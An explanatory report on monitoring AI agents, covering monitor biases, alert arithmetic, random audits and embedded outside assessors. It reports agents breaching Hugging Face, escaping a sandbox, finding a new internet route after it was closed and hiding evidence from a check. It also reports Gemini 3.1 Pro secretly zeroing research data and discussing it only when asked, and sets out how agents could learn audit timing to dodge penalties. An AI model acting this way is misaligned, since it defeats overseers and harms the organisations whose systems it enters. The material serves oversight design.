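AI auditors seem to withstand pressure better when it comes without an argument. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) had nine recent models estimate figures in a fictional manufacturer's accounts, such as how much it should set aside for unpaid debts. Someone then told each model that its estimate was too high or too low, without giving a reason. No model gave way significantly when the client's finance chief wanted a lower figure, the kind of pressure that human auditors have yielded to in similar experiments. When the finance chief also hinted at a job for the human auditor, nearly all the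 models reported the matter to someone more senior.

The two results are compatible. Wang's challengers only said they disagreed, while the model in Strange Loop Canon's experiment argued for its decision. Auditing also has explicit rules about unsupported claims from clients, which the models presumably learned in training. There are no equally well-established rules for judging whether an AI agent went too far.

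Detailed explanations can also make a monitor too suspicious. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. The evidence always included a review that exposed any mistake. The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, no matter how thoroughly the recommending assistant claimed to have checked its work. But longer explanations led three of the five to reject more good recommendations. The worst-affected model went from rejecting 58% of the good ones to rejecting 96%. The other two, both advanced Claude models, barely changed.

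An explanation seems to do less damage when the evidence against it is easy to see. In Arslan's experiment, the trouble came when the auditor had to rely on what the agents chose to report. This is a good reason to give a monitor the full results of an agent's actions instead of the agent's summary.

### Can a model judge its own work?

A company that uses one developer's model for its agents will often find it convenient to monitor them with the same model. Whether this is a bad idea depends partly on how the company does it.

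The riskiest arrangement is to ask an agent to check what it has just done in the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten models rated an action in a new conversation with how they rated it when they had apparently just done it themselves. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in its source material. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, and at 0 after leaking it.

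The bias was strongest for bad work, which made the ratings less useful. In a new conversation, the models rated a working piece of code above a faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when they rated their code in the same reply they wrote it in.

Simply telling a model that it had written something did not have this effect. An easy remedy is therefore to start a new conversation and present the action as material to review. Khullar and colleagues also point out that developers usually test monitors on examples written by other models or by people. A monitor could do well on such a test and still be too lenient about its own actions.

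However, a new conversation may not remove every bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that AI judges favour answers from models in their own family, meaning models from the same developer or line. This appears to be partly due to familiarity. Tokens in answers from a judge's own family were, on average, about twice as predictable to it as tokens in other families' answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured favouritism by 61%.

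The evidence is mixed. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concerns software that describes a model's internal state in words. In one check, judges from the same model family as the writer of the descriptions did no better with them than a judge from another family. The judge running on the same model as the writer did somewhat worse, but that model was also fairly small, so its lower scores may partly reflect weaker ability. Neither of these two studies measured how often a monitor lets misconduct by its own family pass, which is different from preferring one answer to another.

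A monitor might also mislead people on purpose. In an experiment by Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined an AI research project by replacing some of the data with zeros. It let the run appear successful and disclosed the change only when someone asked directly. The model was doing research, not monitoring, but a model that objected to an investigation could conceivably spoil it in a similar way.

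Using a monitor from a different developer reduces these risks but doesn't eliminate them, because models from different companies can share blind spots. A sensible test would be to plant the same breaches in transcripts from several models, have each model monitor all the transcripts, and compare detection rates. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether models from the same company monitor one another less strictly.

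### The monitor reads users' data too

A monitor that reads an agent's transcripts also reads whatever users gave the agent, which might include medical letters, bank statements or messages to a spouse. Chan and colleagues warn that whoever collects this information could abuse it, for example by spying on people or selling their data.

Having software do most of the reading, with people seeing only the transcripts it flags, protects users' privacy less than it might seem. If a company monitors a million harmless runs with a false-positive rate of 5%, it flags 50,000 of them. Staff could then read the private business of up to 50,000 people, though neither they nor their agents did anything wrong. Users may also object to software combing through their messages, whether or not a person sees the result.

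Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the intrusion. Companies could monitor only agents that do high-stakes work, such as dealing with banks or courts. They could also collect less detail, for instance by recording that an agent used an email tool but not keeping the message. Monitoring only high-stakes work seems reasonable as long as people can tell in advance which work that is. Collecting less detail has the same drawback as removing private details from a published log, because the misdirected email would look like any other.

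Another option is aggregate analysis, in which the monitor reads every transcript but reports only totals. Staff might learn that agents mishandled customer data in about 4% of last month's runs, without being able to open any of the transcripts. They would then know that something was wrong with the agent, and AI monitors are better suited to estimating such totals than to catching every case. But nobody could warn the customers whose data had leaked, because nobody would know who they were. The company would also still need people to read some transcripts to measure the monitor's error rates. It could ask users to volunteer theirs, though volunteers may use agents differently from other users.

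The privacy objection is much weaker for agents that a company runs for its own purposes. OpenAI's agents were working on test problems in July, so monitoring them could not have invaded any user's privacy.

When people run an agent on their own computer, no company sees the transcript. Chan and colleagues suggest that a bank, for example, could refuse to deal with such an agent unless it came with proof of monitoring. They also warn that if enough services accepted only agents from approved companies, users could end up stuck with agents that do not serve their interests.

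## How many records must be checked, and who handles the alerts?

METR's staff could manage a 5% false-positive rate during an evaluation. A large company's agents might produce a million transcripts a day, and the same rate would then produce about 50,000 false alerts a day.

### A million transcripts a day

Suppose that 100 of those million transcripts contain a serious breach, and that the company's monitor catches 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts. (The best monitors have done about this well at catching sandbagging.) The monitor flags 80 of the 100 breaches and 49,995 of the 999,900 harmless transcripts, so the staff receive 50,075 alerts. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, a day's alerts take about 8,346 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 1,043 people.

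Only one alert in 626 is real. A reviewer who gets through 48 alerts a day would see a real one about every 13 working days, and people tend to miss things that turn up so rarely.

The table shows what happens if the detection rate stays at 80% and the false-positive rate falls.

| False-positive rate | False alerts | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Reviewers needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
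| 5% | 49,995 | 80 | 1 in 626 | 1,043 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 80 | 1 in 126 | 210 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 80 | 1 in 14 | 23 |

The workload depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, because there are about 10,000 harmless transcripts for every harmful one. A monitor that caught all 100 breaches would add only 20 alerts to the total.

These staffing figures are probably too low because they don't account for reviewers' breaks and cover only a single day. If the agents run all week and the reviewers work five days, the company needs about 1,460 people at the highest rate and 32 at the lowest. Some transcripts also take far longer than ten minutes to review.

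It is also unclear whether a monitor can reach a false-positive rate of 0.1% and still catch 80% of breaches. Raising the monitor's threshold is the simplest way to reduce false alerts, but it also makes the monitor miss more real breaches. METR's collection of transcripts is too small to settle the question. Among its 1,014 harmless runs, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about one, and a monitor with a rate of 0.2% would flag about two. A company would need to test its monitor on tens of thousands of harmless transcripts to distinguish the two rates.

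### Adding a second monitor

Another way to cut false alerts is to have a second monitor read only the transcripts that the first one flagged. If the second monitor has the same error rates, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's, it passes on 64 of the 80 real alerts and about 2,500 of the 49,995 false ones. Reviewing these takes about 53 people instead of 1,043, but the company misses 36 serious breaches a day instead of 20. It could reduce the number of additional misses by using a slower, more capable model as the second monitor, since that monitor has to read only 5% of the transcripts.

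The saving shrinks if the two monitors make the same mistakes, which is quite likely. Two models from one developer probably learned from much the same data, and some harmless transcripts would mislead almost any monitor. For example, if a customer asks an agent to test the security of the customer's own website, the transcript will look a lot like an attack.

Suppose the second monitor wrongly flags half, rather than 5%, of the harmless transcripts that the first wrongly flagged. About 25,000 false alerts then remain, and the company needs more than 520 reviewers. If the two monitors are identical, the second removes none of the false alerts.

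To learn whether the second monitor repeats the first one's false alarms, a company has to test it on transcripts that the first monitor flagged and people then found harmless, rather than on ordinary transcripts. It can reduce these shared errors by using another developer's model as the second monitor, or by hiding the agent's explanations from that monitor.

The company could also use two monitors to catch more breaches, alerting its staff when either one flags a transcript. If the monitors' mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same breach 4% of the time, so together they catch 96 of the 100, though false alerts nearly double to about 97,500. But if the same false explanation from an agent causes both monitors to miss a breach, the second monitor doesn't help catch it.

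### OpenAI's 50 petabytes

Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has been searching its old records for other cases in which its agents misused websites or credentials. It is working back month by month through about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of logs from training and testing. The search uses about 7,000 advanced chips and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to the company's update of 30 September 2026, quoted in Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. AI models first search the logs broadly, then review the results in three more rounds, discarding some each time. Human investigators examine whatever is left.

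OpenAI estimated that one person would need 66 million years to read that much plain English without sleeping. Agents' logs usually contain a lot of code and copied files, so the estimate is a better measure of the archive's size than of how much of it is worth reading.

The cost is about $3 per chip per hour, so it probably covers the computing but not the investigators' pay. At a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour, the 1,043 reviewers in the example would cost about $417,000 a day. A company whose monitor has a high false-positive rate could therefore spend nearly as much on wages as OpenAI is spending on chips.

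By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. After a month of searching, it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face breach. But its warnings came late. Its agents accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June. The review found this in mid-August, and OpenAI notified the four agencies between 10 and 24 September. It did not discover until 29 September that agents had also obtained non-public bushfire data from a New South Wales government site in June. It told the state government after a 48-hour review, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026).

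Each round of AI review can also discard real cases. If each of three rounds kept 80% of the real cases and their mistakes were unrelated, only about half would reach a human investigator. A company can avoid most of this loss by letting more cases through the early rounds, but then its investigators have more to read.

Some of that work falls on outsiders. OpenAI notifies an organisation even when it is unclear whether the data OpenAI's agents opened was meant to be public, and the organisation then has to investigate. This seems reasonable, because a website's owner can usually tell much faster than OpenAI can. Still, some of these organisations will spend time on false alerts about agents they never chose to use.

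### What a random sample can show

A company could also have people read a random sample of transcripts, whether or not a monitor has flagged them. If it selects each transcript with probability *q*, the chance that it overlooks one particular breach is 1 − *q*. The chance that it overlooks all of *k* breaches in separate transcripts is (1 − *q*)^*k*, so the chance that it catches at least one is

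1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If the company checks 1% of its transcripts, it has a 1% chance of catching an agent that commits a single breach. The chance rises to 63% (1 − 0.99^100) if the agent commits 100 breaches, and to 95% if it commits 300.

The formula assumes that readers recognise every breach in the transcripts they read. If they recognise only 70%, the company has to replace *q* with 0.7*q*, and its chance of catching the agent with 100 breaches falls from 63% to about 50%.

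Sampling is a very inefficient way to catch individual breaches. If a day's million transcripts include 100 serious breaches, a 1% sample would contain one of them on average. Reading those 10,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would occupy 208 people. With the best monitor in the table, 23 people reviewing its alerts would find 80 of the breaches.

Sampling works much better for faults that repeat, as agents' faults often do. A company may run thousands of copies of an agent with the same model and instructions, so a mistake one copy makes is likely to appear in others. A reader who finds one misdirected email in the sample could lead the company to a fault that affects hundreds of customers. Readers may also notice a kind of breach that nobody had thought to set the monitor to detect.

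A sample can also put an upper limit on how common breaches are. Suppose people read 3,000 random transcripts and find no breach. If 0.1% of all transcripts contained one, the chance of finding none would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1%. A shortcut for this limit is to divide three by the number of transcripts read. This again assumes that readers recognise every breach. If they recognise 70%, the limit rises to about 0.14%.

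At a million transcripts a day, a rate of 0.1% is 1,000 breaches a day. In the example, where the true number is 100, a sample of 3,000 would contain no breaches about 74% of the time. The company would need to check 30,000 transcripts without finding a breach to put the rate below 0.01%.

Sampling is even less practical for finding out what the monitor misses. The monitor in the example misses 20 serious breaches a day among about 950,000 transcripts it does not flag, so reviewers would have to read about 47,500 unflagged transcripts to find one breach.

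### Can rare checks deter agents?

A check can also prevent breaches if whoever might commit them expects to get caught. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic condition in 1968: the expected penalty must exceed the gain. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain, then deterrence requires

*p* × *F* > *G*

If a breach gains somebody $1,000 and the chance of getting caught is 1%, the penalty must be more than $100,000 to deter it. If the chance is 0.1%, the penalty must be more than $1 million. In principle, a company can check very few records as long as the penalty is large enough. This soon stops working with people, because somebody with $20,000 cannot pay a fine of $1 million.

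*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents. An agent has no savings to lose, but its developer writes the objective the agent is trained to pursue, so the developer can make the penalty for a breach as large as it likes. In the paper's model, the agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, and decides how much effort to put into hiding the unauthorised one. The developer sets the penalty and commits to auditing runs at random.

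Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions. Evidence of a breach must survive the agent's attempts to hide it. The agent must be unable to learn in advance whether it will be audited. And the penalty must be able to exceed the reward for the task.

Suppose a breach earns an agent 10 points, the penalty is 1,000 points, and an audit finds the evidence half the time even after the agent tries to hide it. If the agent loses nothing by hiding the evidence, the developer has to audit more than 10 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 2%, of the runs to deter the breach. If the penalty is only the loss of the 10 points, the same calculation gives 200%, so auditing every run would not be enough. If no evidence ever survives, audits never find anything, so no penalty helps.

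The audits must also be unpredictable. Suppose the agent can give up 2 points to find out whether the developer will audit a run. It can then commit breaches only in runs that the developer won't audit. If the developer audits 60% of runs, the agent gains 10 points in each of the other 40%. That averages 4 points per run, or 2 after subtracting the points it gave up. The developer has to audit at least 80% of runs to remove this gain. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the agent is never caught. The best defence is probably to choose which runs to audit after they have ended, when the agent can no longer act on the answer.

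Gans and Holden use the model to explain the Hugging Face breach. The agents expected OpenAI to check whether they had used the intended vulnerability, and they kept attacking other systems partly to defeat that check. OpenAI's grader did not make this check. The prospect of a check still affected the agents, but much of the effect was to make them try to hide what they had done.

The evidence of the main breach survived, but the penalty and the timing were weak, according to Gans and Holden. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which could take away only their credit for the task. They would have earned no credit anyway on a task they couldn't solve legitimately, and agents that believed they were already disqualified had nothing left to lose. The grader was also fixed in advance, which gave the agents a reason to find out how it worked.

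One remedy is to give agents some credit for stopping. If an unauthorised attempt at a 10-point task has a 70% chance of detection and detection only forfeits the reward, the attempt is worth 3 points on average. That is more than an agent gets if stopping earns no points, but less than it gets if reporting that the task seems impossible earns 4. The developer would have to set the credit carefully, since agents that earn too much for stopping might give up on tasks they could have solved.

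The model also implies that more auditing deters some agents but gives those that still commit breaches more reason to hide them, so audits can catch a smaller share of these agents. If a company finds fewer breaches after increasing its audits, there may be fewer breaches, or the agents may have become better at hiding them.

This analysis is theoretical and has been applied to one incident, after the fact. The agent in the model knows the odds of an audit and weighs them correctly, but real agents may not. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a formal penalty doesn't necessarily change which action an agent prefers. Very rare penalties are also difficult to use in training, because an agent penalized for only one breach in 1,000 may learn little from it. A deployer that buys access to a finished model usually can't change how the developer trained it, so it may have to rely on catching breaches.

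### When more monitoring only makes more work

Penalties can also influence the companies that run agents, although a fined company may find another way to do the same thing. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a regulator that uses AI to detect harmful conduct by a company. Once caught and fined, the company can stop, or it can pay to redesign the practice so that the regulator has to detect it again. The size of the fines is limited.

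As a simplified example, suppose a harmful practice earns a company $10,000 a day, the regulator fines the company $100,000 each time it detects the practice, and a redesign costs $200,000. The first version makes a profit if it runs for more than ten days before the regulator detects it. A redesigned version has to run for more than 30 days, because it must earn back the redesign as well as the next fine. The company's best choice therefore depends on how quickly the regulator detects each version.

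| Time to detect each version | What the company does |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 10 days | Complies from the start |
| 10 to 30 days | Breaks the rule until the first fine, then stops |
| More than 30 days | Redesigns the practice after every fine |

These rows correspond to the model's three outcomes. If the regulator buys AI tools that cut its detection time from 60 days to 40, the company still redesigns after every fine, so the harm continues every day. The regulator, however, now handles about nine cases a year instead of six. Jin and colleagues call this congestion. More spending reduces the harm only once it brings the detection time below 30 days. If the company uses AI to halve the cost of a redesign, that threshold falls to 20 days.

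Congestion becomes a bigger problem when people must review what the AI flags and there are too few reviewers. Jin and colleagues conclude that the false-positive rate then matters as much as how intensively the regulator looks for violations.

The model's argument against small monitoring budgets depends on the company breaking the rules deliberately and adapting when the regulator catches it. A company that leaks customers' data by accident has no reason to look for a new way to leak it, so a regulator that catches a few more leaks probably does reduce the harm.

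The model may fit some agents better than it fits careless companies. OpenAI closed its agents' route to the internet on 5 and 6 July, and they had found another by 8 July. The agents faced no fine, but the repair left them with the same reason to get out and only modestly more work to do so.

### Keeping the queue under control

Even a good monitor can produce more alerts than people can handle if conditions change. The company's 23 reviewers can handle 1,104 alerts a day, slightly more than the 1,080 that arrive at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If a new version of the agent behaves a little differently and the rate rises to 0.2%, the reviewers receive 2,080 alerts a day and fall behind by 976 each day. After a week, they have more than six days' work waiting, and a new alert has to wait that long even if it is real. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues,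 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among possible failures.

Raising the daily quota can easily hide the shortage of reviewers from managers. If each reviewer has to close 90 alerts a day instead of 48, the queue disappears, but each alert gets about five minutes and reviewers probably recognise fewer breaches. With a firm limit per reviewer, the extra alerts stay in the queue, where managers can see them. In the example, a limit of 40 a day would require 27 reviewers and leave some time for difficult cases.

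Reviewers should also take the most dangerous alerts first. The monitor's score may not help much in ranking them, since METR's monitors rarely gave scores other than 0 or 10. It is probably better to rank alerts by what the agent was able to do, so that an alert about an agent that can transfer money comes before one about an agent that can only search a help page.

The same sorting helps reviewers find more breaches without reading more transcripts. Suppose 20,000 of the million transcripts involve passwords or customers' data, and these contain 80 of the 100 serious breaches. Reviewers who read 10,000 transcripts sampled from the whole million would find about one serious breach. If they sampled the 10,000 from the risky group, they would find about 40.

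The company should still read some of the transcripts it sorted into the low-risk group, because it may have sorted them badly. Anyone at OpenAI who trusted the sandbox would probably have put the July evaluations in that group.

A company can plant known breaches in the transcripts to measure what ordinary sampling can't. If it plants 100 and the monitor flags 80, the monitor's true detection rate for breaches of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. The company can also follow each planted breach through the later steps to see whether a reviewer recognises it, whether anyone escalates it and how long that takes.

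If the company plants two fake breaches among each reviewer's 48 daily alerts, checking them takes about 4% of the reviewer's time. After 20 working days, the company has 40 results per reviewer, which is enough to identify someone who misses half of the breaches but too few to distinguish a reviewer who catches 85% from one who catches 95%. The fake breaches may also help reviewers stay alert. Someone outside the team has to keep a list of them so that nobody warns a customer about a leak that didn't happen.

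Finally, the company needs to decide what happens when the queue gets too long. It could set its software to pause an agent when a high-risk alert about that agent has waited for 30 minutes. A milder version would let the agent keep working but stop it from doing anything irreversible, such as sending an email. Like these measures, OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule prevents a delay in reviewing an alert from giving the agent more time to act.

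Such a rule is practical only if false alerts are rare. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the company in the example would receive about 35 alerts a minute, and its agents would be paused much of the time unless it had over 1,000 reviewers. At 0.1%, it would receive an alert about every 80 seconds, which seven or eight people on duty at all hours could barely handle.

Pausing agents also hurts users, since a false alert could delay a customer's urgent refund. The company loses money too, which gives it a good reason to hire more reviewers or improve its monitor. But it would be cheaper to raise the monitor's threshold until the alerts stopped, so the managers whose agents get paused should not set the threshold.

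## Who should be paid to watch, and by whom?

A manager who loses money whenever the company pauses an agent has a reason to discourage the monitor from reporting problems. Outside auditors can face a similar conflict of interest if the company they check pays them and decides whether to rehire them. The best experiment on this problem and how to reduce it involved pollution auditors in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

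Private auditors checked the emissions of industrial plants in the state of Gujarat, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, when 59% actually were. The auditors therefore passed at least 52 of every 59 violators. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because careless mistakes would not tend to fall just under the limit.

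Suppose an auditor earns $500 a year from a plant and expects to keep it as a client for five more years. If the plant would replace an auditor who failed it, honestly reporting a failure would cost the auditor $2,500 in fees.

The experiment changed four things for the plants in the treatment group:

- Auditors were assigned to plants at random.
- They received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Other people re-checked some of their readings.
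- Later in the experiment, they could earn bonuses for accuracy.

Auditors then reported more truthfully, and Duflo and colleagues describe a very significant fall in the share of plants falsely reported as compliant. The plants in turn reduced their emissions, even though the auditors had no power to make them do so. Apparently, plants had more reason to cut their pollution once they could no longer count on a false report.

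Each change deals with a different weakness. Random assignment removes the $2,500 that honesty costs the auditor, whose next job no longer depends on pleasing this plant. But it gives the auditor no reason to do the work. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could save the $200 cost of a site visit by inventing a number. If being caught costs the auditor $2,000, re-checks must catch more than 10% of invented numbers to make the visit worthwhile. A bonus for accuracy also gives the auditor a reason to make the visit.

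The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because plants in the treatment group got the changes as a package. The bonuses came later, but by then auditors also had more experience with the re-checks, so either could explain a later improvement. A government that copied only the central pool might get much less of the benefit.

### Six possible watchers

An AI company's agents could be watched by several kinds of people, and the problem of who pays looks different for each.

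| Who watches | What they can see | What they gain from finding a problem | Who can dismiss them | Who bears the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own staff | Potentially everything | Often little, and perhaps trouble with colleagues | The developer | The developer |
| Auditors the developer hires | Whatever the contract allows | Reputation, at the risk of losing a client | The developer | The developer |
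| Auditors paid from an industry levy | Whatever the levy's rules allow | Reputation, and perhaps a bonus for accuracy | Whoever runs the levy | All developers |
| Public examiners | Whatever the law allows | Professional credit | The government | Taxpayers, or developers through fees |
| Deployers or their insurers | Mostly the deployer's own logs | Smaller losses | The deployer, which can also change insurer | The deployer |
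| Charities, journalists and volunteers | Public or leaked records, and whatever a developer offers | Reputation, and progress towards their cause | Their funders or editors, though a developer can end their access | Donors, readers or the volunteers |

The developer's own staff are hard to replace because they are the only people in the table who can normally read a transcript and stop the agent within minutes. But OpenAI's staff noticed their agents on the internet in late May 2026, and that information apparently never reached the right people. An outsider is therefore most useful for checking whether the staff are reading the records and acting on what they find.

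Deployers have an interest in catching errors that cost them money. But in the earlier example of the misdirected email, the company bore only a tenth of the loss, which was too little to justify reading the record. An insurer that covers the company's losses has the same small stake. If the law made the company compensate the customer in full, the insurer would have ten times as much at stake and more reason to insist on monitoring.

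An insurer does have the advantage of serving many clients. If 1,000 of them use the same agent, the insurer can pay once to investigate a fault and warn them all, which avoids the free-rider problem. But it could instead raise its prices or refuse to cover agents, without reading any logs. There is little direct evidence about which option insurers would choose. A deployer's logs also wouldn't show them what happened while the developer was training the model.

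### Auditors the developer hires

Anthropic has begun paying for an outside evaluator, though it argues that it would be better if someone else paid. In September 2026 it chose the consulting firm Accenture to test its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

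Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pool or from government, but will fund the work directly because neither source exists yet. Accenture also uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, more widely than any other customer.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out what evaluators need, including expertise and independence. It rules out evaluators who own shares in the company and says they should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend much on the fee. But it has built Anthropic's product into so much of its own work that reporting the product as unsafe could be awkward.

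None of this shows that Accenture will be lenient. A firm that sells its judgement to many clients could lose far more from a scandal than from losing one contract. But the Gujarat auditors also had reputations to protect, and under the old arrangement that clearly wasn't enough to keep their reports honest.

In July 2026, Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (discussed by the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). If developers can choose and pay their auditors, they will have much the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. An annual audit would be far too slow to stop an attack, but it could show whether a company's monitors cover all its agents.

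### Watchers who take no fee

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment for its assessments. Its policy allows it to accept free computing credits, as it did for the Hugging Face investigation, but it has to raise money elsewhere. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR told potential donors that each of its main areas of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026.

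But an assessor who doesn't need a company's money still needs its records. During the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model involved or retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and had to ask for more. OpenAI later gave them a much fuller set and invited them back twice, which they say greatly strengthened the report.

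OpenAI also set the dates the investigators could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions left out three topics that METR had earlier suggested for investigations of this kind: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The first and third could have led the investigators to the May message board and the staff who had seen it. Instead, the public learned about the board and those staff from OpenAI.

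The need for access can also influence what investigators write. Wijk and colleagues disclose that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for the disclosure, but an assessor with a legal right to the records would have had less reason to worry about discouraging companies.

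Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

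I think the objection about revocable authority describes the arrangement accurately, but METR has published conclusions that Anthropic must have found unwelcome.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. They tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

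The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

A critical review shows that METR is willing to criticise a company that gives it access, but readers can't tell whether METR would have been harsher if it had nothing to lose, because they never see what an assessor chooses to leave out.

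### Six assessors inside Anthropic

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff broader access, similar to that of its own employees. The six have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

Under the terms Anthropic announced, it cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers.

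Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a high-access assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

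The assessors with more access published a smaller share of their best evidence than Jurkovic and colleagues, who had nothing redacted. People who see more secrets have more to leave out, so the public does not automatically learn more when assessors get wider access. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement instead of checking the evidence themselves.

METR did use the access to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

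### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are much more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they can see anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

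Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce had found the same tendencies in that model before the attack, it could not have told the public under these terms, but it could have told the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted report.

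Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

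OpenAI also keeps a list of employees who may speak to Apollo. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who saw agents on the internet in late May and thought managers were ignoring it would have a good reason to tell an outsider, but if OpenAI would hear about it first, they would have an equally good reason to stay silent.

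Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list.

METR's part looks the most useful for finding breaches in records nobody has read. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. It will choose what to examine, within agreed limits, and will have transcripts from the run, versions of the model saved during training, and the monitoring records. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to another test of its monitors, and its announcement links to a proposal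 METR published in October 2026 for assessments of this kind.

Goodfire, by contrast, will analyse the inside of OpenAI's models mainly to help OpenAI's own staff fix problems. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it provides little independent scrutiny of OpenAI.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a whole because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it does not keep Altman's promise. Both points seem fair. Apollo Research had argued for much more in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published seven weeks before its pilot began. It wrote that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that useful outside testing requires the same access that employees have.

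### Do the secrets justify the limits?

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It described its redactions in November as an attempt to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If faster progress by other developers makes AI more dangerous, that is a safety reason as well as a commercial one.

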